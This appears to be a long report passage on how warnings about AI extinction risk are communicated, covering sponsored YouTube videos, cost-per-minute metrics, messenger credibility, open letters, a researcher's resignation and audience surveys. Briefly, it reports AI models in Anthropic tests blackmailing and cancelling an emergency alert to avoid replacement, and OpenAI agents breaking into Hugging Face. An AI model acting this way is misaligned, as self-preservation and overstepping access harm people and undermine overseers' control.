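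Podcasts sometimes move people to act. Trazzi reports that one interview with Yampolskiy led many people to sign up to PauseAI, a protest group, though he gives no number. But campaigners cannot buy or schedule an invitation from Rogan, and both he and Fridman have also interviewed people building AI, including Sam Altman. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, are sceptical of the warning and make fun of claims about AI's power on their own show, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*.

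### Paid persuasion and disclosure

People may believe a warning from Green that they would ignore from ControlAI, which makes him worth paying but also makes the payment troubling. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason, 2025), a blog post about the SciShow episode, contrasts it with an iPad review that stops for an advertisement for screen protectors. "The video itself is the advertisement," fromjason writes of the SciShow episode, whereas viewers of the iPad review can tell the review from the advertisement.

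Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* makes a similar distinction for YouTube. A sponsorship generally promotes the sponsor without working its message into the content, whereas an endorsement carries a message that reflects the creator's own beliefs. The SciShow episode fits neither description well, because ControlAI's message was the content but Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". According to fromjason, Green nearly quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in the video but left out the word "extinction". He may have been keeping to what he was willing to say, but viewers then followed a link to a group whose main concern is extinction.

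Green answered that he wants viewers to hear a range of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Bernie Sanders, Nate Soares, and critics of AI hype. This is a reasonable defence of his work as a whole, but it does not help someone who saw only the sponsored episode.

Some of the criticism is weaker. Carl Brown, who makes videos about software and whom ControlAI had also approached, said the group seemed to act as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". That seems inconsistent with its campaign to ban the superintelligence that the leading companies are trying to build. And fromjason claims that Nobel laureates signed a different document, but Hinton and Demis Hassabis, both laureates, signed the one Green cited.

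In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a large YouTube audience, said someone had offered her money to tell viewers that AI will kill them. As Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is making us anxious about AI?") retells it, a lobbying group that would not name its funders sent her a finished script that specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. Hossenfelder refused, and said creators keep most such deals secret.

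In *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"*, a reply on a physics blog, 4gravitons (2026) argues that the offer to Hossenfelder would have been normal for a different YouTuber. Foundations and government agencies have long paid for educational television, and nobody thinks worse of *Sesame Street* for it. The post distinguishes people who teach what others have established from people whose followers want their independent judgement. Hossenfelder belongs to the second group, so approaching her was a mistake. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover everything in her account. Sponsors of children's television don't normally dictate the presenter's expression, and the risk of extinction from AI is much less settled than what those programmes teach.

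The AI industry's supporters also pay influencers. Huxiu reports that Build American AI, which opposes strict regulation, offered creators $5,000 for each optimistic post. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favoured the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Hardly any of the posts mentioned a payment. Model Republic has a side in this dispute, because it belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies and took in a Frame fellow in 2026, but it has published its data, so readers can check its findings.

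The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which lets them decide how prominently to do so. Such a label also identifies only the funder. After Hossenfelder's account, viewers might reasonably want to know who wrote the script and whether the creator was free to disagree with it. A sponsor with nothing to hide could let creators disclose this on screen too.

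### Minutes of attention per dollar

Manifund had been paying for videos about AI safety, and Austin Chen, who runs it, wanted to know what the money was buying. In September 2025 Abramovitch and Chen proposed a way to compare channels:

weighted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight

Dividing the result by the cost gives weighted minutes per dollar.

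The first three terms estimate how long people spent watching. Abramovitch used creators' own data where he had it, and otherwise assumed the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. The fidelity weight measures how well a minute of the video gets an important idea across, relative to an average minute of Miles's videos. It is ¼ if someone would swap four minutes of the video for one of his. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear. A donor who wants people to change careers might give "pause AI" a weight of 0.5.

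Abramovitch estimated that people had spent 31.6 million minutes watching Miles's channel. He put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years:

31.6 million minutes ÷ $1 million ≈ 32 minutes per dollar

For comparison, he looked at the 2025 Super Bowl, where a 30-second advertisement cost about $8 million and reached 120 million people:

120 million people × 0.5 minutes ÷ $8 million = 7.5 minutes per dollar

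Before weighting, Miles gets about four times as much attention per dollar as a Super Bowl advertisement, even though the Super Bowl figure excludes production costs. Advertising an existing video on YouTube costs about as much per minute as a Super Bowl advertisement. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would be slightly cheaper, at 10 minutes per dollar.

These are averages over money already spent, and they don't measure what a donor's next dollar would buy. Nobody could give Miles $8 million and expect it to quickly produce 250 million more minutes.

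### Disputes over the data

Trazzi also posts short clips about AI on TikTok, and Abramovitch had credited them with 18 minutes per dollar. Trazzi replied that the correct figure was 389. Abramovitch had underestimated the time people spent watching by about a factor of ten, because TikTok doesn't make that number easy to find. They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted the four weeks for which he had a grant, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch insisted on all thirteen weeks of clips, since unpaid work also takes time that a person could spend on something else. With thirteen weeks of viewing and thirteen weeks of cost:

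4.15 million minutes ÷ $26,000 ≈ 160 minutes per dollar

Even on Abramovitch's accounting, the clips therefore did about nine times better than he had first reported, and five times better than Miles. The audience weight reverses that order. Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers a weight of 12 and TikTok's a weight of 2:

Miles: 31.6 × 12 ≈ 379

TikTok clips: 160 × 2 = 320

If Miles's weight were 10 instead of 12, the clips would be slightly ahead again. Trazzi thinks his own audience deserves a 3 because 61% of them are over 35 and most live in rich countries. That would put the clips well ahead, at 480. Abramovitch also gave the clips a fidelity weight of only 0.1, which would leave them far behind.

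Miles's weight of 12 came largely from Abramovitch's conversations with fifty people, most of whom he had met at social events and a shared workspace in San Francisco that are popular with people interested in AI. They are a good sample of the people a donor might want to recruit for research. Their views provide little evidence about which videos would help to build public support for a law, so a campaigner with that aim should choose different weights.

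Miles himself then gave better numbers in the comments. People had watched 46.4 million minutes of video on his channel and roughly 97 million minutes of his Computerphile videos. He thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. These figures give about 479 minutes per dollar, fifteen times the original estimate, although they leave out his unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent. His guest videos on an established channel got twice as much viewing time as his own channel, which supports ControlAI's decision to go to creators who already have viewers.

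The figures for podcasts were probably too high. If the average viewer watches 33% of a two-hour episode, that is 40 minutes, but at the 12% Trazzi saw on his own podcasts, it is about 14 minutes. Abramovitch had also counted all 17 million views of the Future of Life Institute's channel as podcast views, although most were of three short films about killer drones and nuclear war.

Nearly everyone in this argument had a stake in it. Trazzi wanted a better score and later became a Frame fellow. Chen later co-founded Frame, and an early pitch for a similar fellowship at Mox, the San Francisco workspace, included a promise of "approximately 120 viewer minutes" per dollar. The calculation is still useful because Abramovitch published his assumptions and creators could correct them within days. But the corrections changed figures by factors of roughly three, nine and fifteen, so a donor should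 ignore small differences in the ranking.

### Minutes watched are not changed minds

One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. A minute of video is useful only if it leads to something else, such as a new belief, a donation or a letter to a legislator.

Counting minutes also treats the hundredth minute as equal to the first. Under the formula, 4 million people watching for an hour (240 million minutes) count for more than 100 million people watching for two minutes (200 million). One reader would prefer the larger audience, because the most important points come first. Abramovitch agreed that later minutes are worth somewhat less, but asked when anyone had taken action because of a one-minute video. Spartz's advertising income fits a view between these two. He made about $4 per thousand views on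 a ten-minute video and $7 on a forty-minute one, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. Short clips earn far less than either, which suggests advertisers don't expect them to influence people much.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposes counting the actions that viewers take. His best example is "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a video by a small animation channel called Siliconversations. The whole video was about emailing a representative through a tool that ControlAI had built. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or about one for every 40 views. A video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

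A campaign that needs emails before a vote should therefore pay for a video with one simple request, even if fewer people watch it. The email count can include several from the same person, though, and legislators may give little weight to messages from an online tool. Trazzi also warns against judging every video by the emails it produces. He needed a podcast, the full text and two videos before he felt he understood "AI 2027", and none of them would have done well if judged by emails sent that week. He suggests comparing clips with clips and podcasts with podcasts. Surveys can test more directly whether a video changes opinions, but few channels have used them.

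### Titles that reward alarm

YouTube recommends a video to more people when those who are shown it click and keep watching. Before they click, they see only a title and a picture, so few people may ever watch a careful video with a dull title. Spartz's blackmail video got its 10 million views only after he put "murder" in the title. The title may not have been the cause, since YouTube sometimes starts recommending old videos for other reasons, but a creator who sees that happen will probably choose the stronger word next time.

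The word had some basis in one of Anthropic's experiments, where an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. Many of the models cancelled the alert to the emergency services. But the executive was fictional, and Anthropic stressed how contrived the situation was. Coverage of the blackmail result also left out important conditions. Huxiu points out that headlines and short videos repeated the most striking figure, a 96% rate of blackmail, without explaining that the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's legitimate options.

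People who watch Spartz's video can hear the background, but many more only see the title as they scroll past and learn just that an AI tried to murder someone. If they later find out that nobody was in danger, they have a reason to doubt the next warning, including one about a real incident. But the accurate title had informed hardly anyone, because so few people clicked on it. A title such as "AI let a man die in a safety test" would have kept most of the alarm and told people that the event was a test. It is impossible to know whether it would have reached 10 million.

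Spartz has since shifted from news about AI companies towards stories about how a superintelligence might take over the world, because he thinks stories stir "the most primal caveman emotion". There is no risk of misreporting an experiment in such a story, as long as the title makes clear that it is fiction.

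## Choosing who speaks: scientists, company insiders and public figures

Most people can't check a claim about superintelligence for themselves, so they judge a warning partly by whether the speaker knows the subject, gains from being believed, and risked or lost anything by speaking up. Hardly anyone who talks about AI does well on all three, because those who know the newest systems best usually earn their living by building them, and most people with no stake in the industry have never seen an unreleased model.

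### What makes a speaker believable

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students read identical articles attributed to different sources. One article argued that atomic submarines were feasible. Some students were told it came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students adopted an article's view much more often when they trusted its source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because some students who had trusted the source no longer agreed with the article and some who had distrusted it now did. If warnings about AI work the same way, a trusted messenger helps most when the audience will make a decision soon after hearing the warning.

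A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues tested whether people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Participants read the views of either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued that courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they needed more. AI company staff who warn about AI can benefit from the same effect, but only with listeners who think the warning hurts the company. Other listeners see the warning as advertising for a powerful product.

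Few people give up a lot of money to say something they don't believe, so such a sacrifice is good evidence that a speaker is sincere, though it does little to show that they are right.

### Whom Americans trust about AI

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a Morning Consult poll from May 2026. Respondents trusted independent scientists most to make decisions about AI, with 54% trusting them "a lot" or "some", compared with 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. But when heavy users of AI had to choose between a company head and their member of Congress on AI regulation, 44% chose the company head and 34% the politician.

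Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, asked whom people trust for guidance on AI safety. Respondents trusted university researchers most, followed by international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, rising to about one in four among those who knew most about what AI can already do, so famous spokespeople may be less persuasive to better-informed audiences.

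Companies look better in some polls. Fathom (2025) found that 50% of Americans trusted technology companies to govern AI, close to the 56% who trusted independent experts. People may trust a company more than its chief executive, and "trust" is a weaker answer than "trust a lot".

Being a scientist doesn't guarantee the public's trust. ScienceBlog reports on a study in which Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists. This may be because many AI scientists work for the companies whose products worry people.

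Most of these surveys ask who should make decisions about AI, but people can believe someone's warning without wanting them in charge. A direct test would show randomly chosen groups the same extinction warning attributed to different speakers, but nobody seems to have published one. Engagious' dial tests come closest. Liberals and conservatives reacted differently to the company chiefs' warnings, which suggests that the best messenger depends on the audience.

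### Geoffrey Hinton's case

Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 after ten years there. He told the *New York Times* that he wanted to speak freely about the risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away and was now lowering that estimate. He had not signed that spring's letter calling for a pause because he did not want to criticise AI companies while working for one.

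Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he resigned from Google, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. His credibility came mostly from warning about his own life's work. He also said publicly that Google had acted very responsibly, which made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled employee.

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 and warned in his short banquet speech that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. In August 2025 he told an industry conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby is a rare case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Journalists could repeat the image, and it offered some hope. But nobody knows how to reliably give a machine such instincts, so the original problem of control remains unsolved.

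Expertise is a limited reason to believe someone. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense. Critics also remember that Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, yet hospitals still employ them. Knowing how neural networks learn does not make someone good at predicting their effects on the world. Listeners can't settle a disagreement between prize-winners by comparing their prizes, so campaigners also collect large numbers of signatures.

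### Four open letters

| Letter | Who signed | What it asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many academics | A six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Heavy coverage, but no pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Leading academics and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority | The president of the European Commission quoted it in full |
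| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, clergy, celebrities and political figures from left and right | A prohibition until the technology is safe and the public agrees | Heavy coverage, but no prohibition |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | US support for tools that could slow AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the most specific of the four. It set a threshold and a minimum length for the pause, and called for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. It also proposed further measures, including new regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

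Many people signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development without agreeing with it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed to give companies an excuse for caution and to get the attention of regulators and the public. The sample is small, and people with unusual reasons may have been more likely to reply. Still, given these answers, it is risky to cite a signature on a long letter as evidence that the signatory believes any particular sentence in it.

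Max Tegmark, who organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that by September the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI, and that the White House had persuaded companies to make voluntary safety commitments. But Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors had lost credibility with developers by implying that only they cared about humanity. Hoffman had a commercial interest in continuing AI development, as did the letter's most famous signatory, Elon Musk, who registered his own AI company, xAI, the month the letter came out.

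The Center for AI Safety's statement, released two months after the pause letter, was 22 words long and proposed no policy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that it was short in order to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, as holo.mg's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* recounts. This approach worked, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies, authors of the standard textbooks and professors from Chinese universities, though nobody from Meta's leadership. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, whereas the pause letter had briefly carried false names, including LeCun's.

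A single sentence is also easy for a politician to use. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament, then proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change (von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was interested in the subject before the statement came out, and had met the heads of the same three companies six days earlier (UK government (2023), in *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*). He announced a global AI summit in June, when, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were in a panic and hundreds of experts had just signed the statement. The statement probably made the summit easier to justify.

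The Future of Life Institute's short 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including Hinton, Bengio, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement, were not among the first signatories.

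The signatories interpreted the statement differently. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bloomberg Government nevertheless headlined its article *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that when companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and sells advertising, none of which the statement prohibits.

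Readers learn very little from the number of signatures on an open letter. In July 2026, the site for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while a different page of the institute's website gave 134,015. Almost everyone who reads about an open letter sees only the first few names.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the only one of the four that was open only to insiders. Its signatories work for frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The first 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's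 AI division, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August.

The AI workers who signed did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Readers could easily have missed this, because the headline on a CNN story, ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the request for that option as a call to slow down.

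Most of these employees risked little by signing. The head of Anthropic had signed the same text, and, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. The letter is strong because rivals signed it together. Each company fears that if it slows down alone, a less careful one will overtake it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows the others are worried and knows that the others know it. A company has less to lose by proposing a limit if it can see that its rivals would accept one too. OpenAI then endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

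### Breadth or precision

One test of a demand's precision is whether an outsider could tell if it had been met. Anyone could see that the laboratories did not pause for six months in 2023, so journalists could report that the letter had failed. Nobody can say whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI has become a global priority, so the one-sentence statement can't fail in the same way. The superintelligence statement falls between them. It would be clear whether a legislature had passed a prohibition, but people would argue about when scientists had reached a consensus and who should count them. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for an effort whose funding by Washington would be easy to confirm, though it would be hard to tell whether the resulting tools were good enough.

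People are generally less likely to sign a statement if it demands something that would restrict them. The company heads signed a sentence about extinction that committed them to nothing, but did not sign calls for a pause or a prohibition. The vague sentence may still have been more useful in 2023, when many officials were hearing about the risk for the first time and mainly needed to know that serious people believed in it. By 2026 politicians had heard the warning many times and would have learned little from another statement of concern. A campaigner with a bill already before a legislature probably gains more from fifty signatures supporting that bill than from a thousand on a general warning.

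### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down for the press. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

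He gave up shares in Anthropic to speak out. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left the company after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. This counters the suspicion that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Axios noted that most researchers who had left Google over safety had done so after years of work and presumably kept their shares.

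Coxon's main contribution was to report what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm or deny. He did not reveal an accident or a secret document. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead the company to do so.

Several of them confirmed it within a day. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Fortune (2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They agreed with Coxon about what people in the companies think, but that did not commit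 them to his view that the work is irresponsible, and they kept their jobs. Sceptical readers may have found their replies more convincing than the thread itself, since they still had careers and shares to protect.

### Why the thread spread so far

Axios reported that the thread's first post had over 115 million views on 9 September, and Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, reported over 150 million the next day. Views count how often the post appeared on a screen, and one person can see it several times, so some reports overstated its reach when they said it had reached 100 million people.

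Earlier resignations drew much smaller audiences than Coxon's. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 with a post that got 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. His letter got about 1 million views in two days according to Lichtenberg, but more than 7 million according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. Leike and Sharma were both more senior than Coxon, so rank does not explain the difference.

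Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. When Hinton left Google, most people were still amazed by ChatGPT, and when Leike left OpenAI, much of the public saw the story as an office quarrel. Around February and March 2026, American opinion turned against data centres. By September, at least 71% of people opposed having one nearby, and politicians from both parties had moved to restrict them. Someone annoyed about an electricity bill may be more willing to hear that the company behind it is reckless, even without accepting an argument about superintelligence. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face weeks before, so readers had a recent example of AI systems getting out of control.

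Coxon's audience may owe much of its size to chance. Lichtenberg cites the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who describe "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated, whether or not the evidence has changed. An early share by the right account can start one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Leike.

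Leike's post was worded very differently from Coxon's, although Lichtenberg calls the two nearly identical. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a problem for a company's managers. Leike also joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks. Sharma wrote about several world crises at once. Coxon said plainly that the technology could kill the reader, and soon. A handful of cases is too few to tell how much each of these differences mattered, but the wording is the one that the next person to resign can control.

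That person could also give readers something to do. Forlini complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon addressed his request to colleagues in the industry, but nearly all of his readers worked somewhere else. In the language of fear appeal research, he gave people a severe threat without a remedy, when more of them were listening than ever before.

### When a company head agrees

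Amodei's reply was unusual for an employer. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he wrote, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. At the same time, he published what paddo sums up as a plan to keep building. Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Governments could block dangerous training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

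Company heads know what their unreleased models can do and have the power to act on their own warnings. They also have the most obvious self-interest of any messenger. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But the waiting period is evidence against it, because it would hold back whichever company has the strongest model, often Anthropic. A company head who wants the public to believe a warning is most likely to succeed by stressing the measures that would most disadvantage the company.

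Citing Amodei can both help and hurt campaigners who want a halt. His agreement that AI is dangerous makes it very hard to dismiss the danger as a fantasy of outsiders. But citing him also raises the question of why he keeps building AI, and his answer, that less careful people would otherwise build it first, is an argument against one developer stopping alone.

### Allies from left and right

Within about two days of Coxon's thread, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who Soares thought had never understood the danger, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing models that are "out of control". None of this committed anyone to a vote, but Lichtenberg found no response to the earlier warnings that was as fast or as bipartisan.

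A year before, the superintelligence statement had also brought political opponents together. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. An alliance like this protects the issue from dividing voters by party, as climate change did after politicians took opposite sides. If Bannon and Rice both want superintelligence stopped, neither party's voters can easily treat the demand as the other side's cause. The public has not yet divided by party on whether AI poses a risk. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw at least some risk to society from AI.

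These allies have little technical expertise, but campaigners need them because an audience like Bannon's may accept a warning from him that it would reject from a professor. However, the full list of signatories is public, and a Democrat who has never heard of Hinton may be put off by Bannon's name. Celebrities involve a similar but milder trade-off. Bloomberg's headline named Prince Harry before Hinton, which probably attracted readers who would have skipped an article about a computer scientist, but made the story partly about the prince.

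Members of the alliance also agree more on what to stop than on what to do instead. The strictest proposals depend on an international treaty with inspectors, and Bannon has spent years attacking international institutions. The prohibition would end only when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, yet Eom and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats differ over whether scientists have the public's interests in mind. Sanders talks about workers and billionaires, while religious signatories talk about human dignity. The members can leave these differences out of a short statement, but to write a bill they would have to name an agency, give it powers and decide who pays.

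So far, such different allies have found it easier to work together on more immediate harms. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, which had gathered Rice's signature. The agencies and the institute are to train crisis counsellors and set up a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots.

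## Measuring whether minds changed

Campaigners usually report how many people watched, bought or signed something, but these counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. To find that out, researchers have to ask people, and the answers depend on whom they ask, when they ask, and how they word the questions.

### An evening at Harvard

A pre/post survey asks the same people the same questions before and after they encounter a message, without a comparison group. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, describe one from a public talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the MIRI book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience then asked questions for another 13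 minutes.

Audience members answered the surveys anonymously. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. About 180 people attended, but the researchers could match only 89 across both surveys.

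The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and six went down. Newcomers to the subject moved the most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
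| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. None of the people who claimed expert knowledge raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the objections, such as the point that an AI trained on human writing may be better at interpreting human values. Two people are too few to show a pattern, but forum members had also predicted that the book would persuade few readers who already had detailed views.

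Luck is an unlikely explanation for the overall rise. Kestin and Soares compared two possibilities. Either people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, or they went up as often as these 35 people did:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The result is about 3,734 times more probable under the second possibility. That is strong evidence that something in the hour raised people's answers, but it does not show what. People who have just listened to an author may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had a stake in the result.

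The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was around 50%, and 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, while 70% of American voters polled in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 agreed with the statement. People who choose to attend an evening talk called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" are a poor guide to how others would react. Kestin and Soares also did not question anyone again later to see whether any change lasted, and the effects of climate films often faded within weeks.

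Organisers of a popular talk could get better evidence cheaply by allocating seats by lottery. They would survey winners and losers on the same days, then again two months later. If the winners' average rose by six points and the losers' by one, the talk would account for about five points of the winners' rise.

An older set of tests used a question less likely to draw merely polite answers. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, showed news articles and videos about extinction from AI to people in the United States and the Netherlands. Beforehand, participants listed what they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, without any prompt to think about AI. When they made the list again afterwards, more of them included AI. This was useful because many in the field then doubted that ordinary people could follow the argument. But someone who has just watched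 a video about AI could easily list it from memory without being much more worried.

### Three years of polls

Repeated polls can show whether a whole country has changed its mind, which a survey of one audience cannot. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% chose one of the two most concerned answers. In November YouGov (2023) asked another 1,989 adults the same question, and 43% chose one of those answers. Between the two polls, Hinton left Google and the one-sentence extinction statement was published. Concern did not rise, even though warnings about extinction received more news coverage in that period than ever before.

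In Britain, YouGov (2023) asks a different question, which lets people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI, and the figure rose by ten percentage points between early 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT may explain why only the British figure jumped, because the British series began before its release and the first American poll came after it.

Concern in the United States has grown since then, but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned about it in 2023 and 61% were in September 2026. Among conservatives, the figure went from 45% to 44%.

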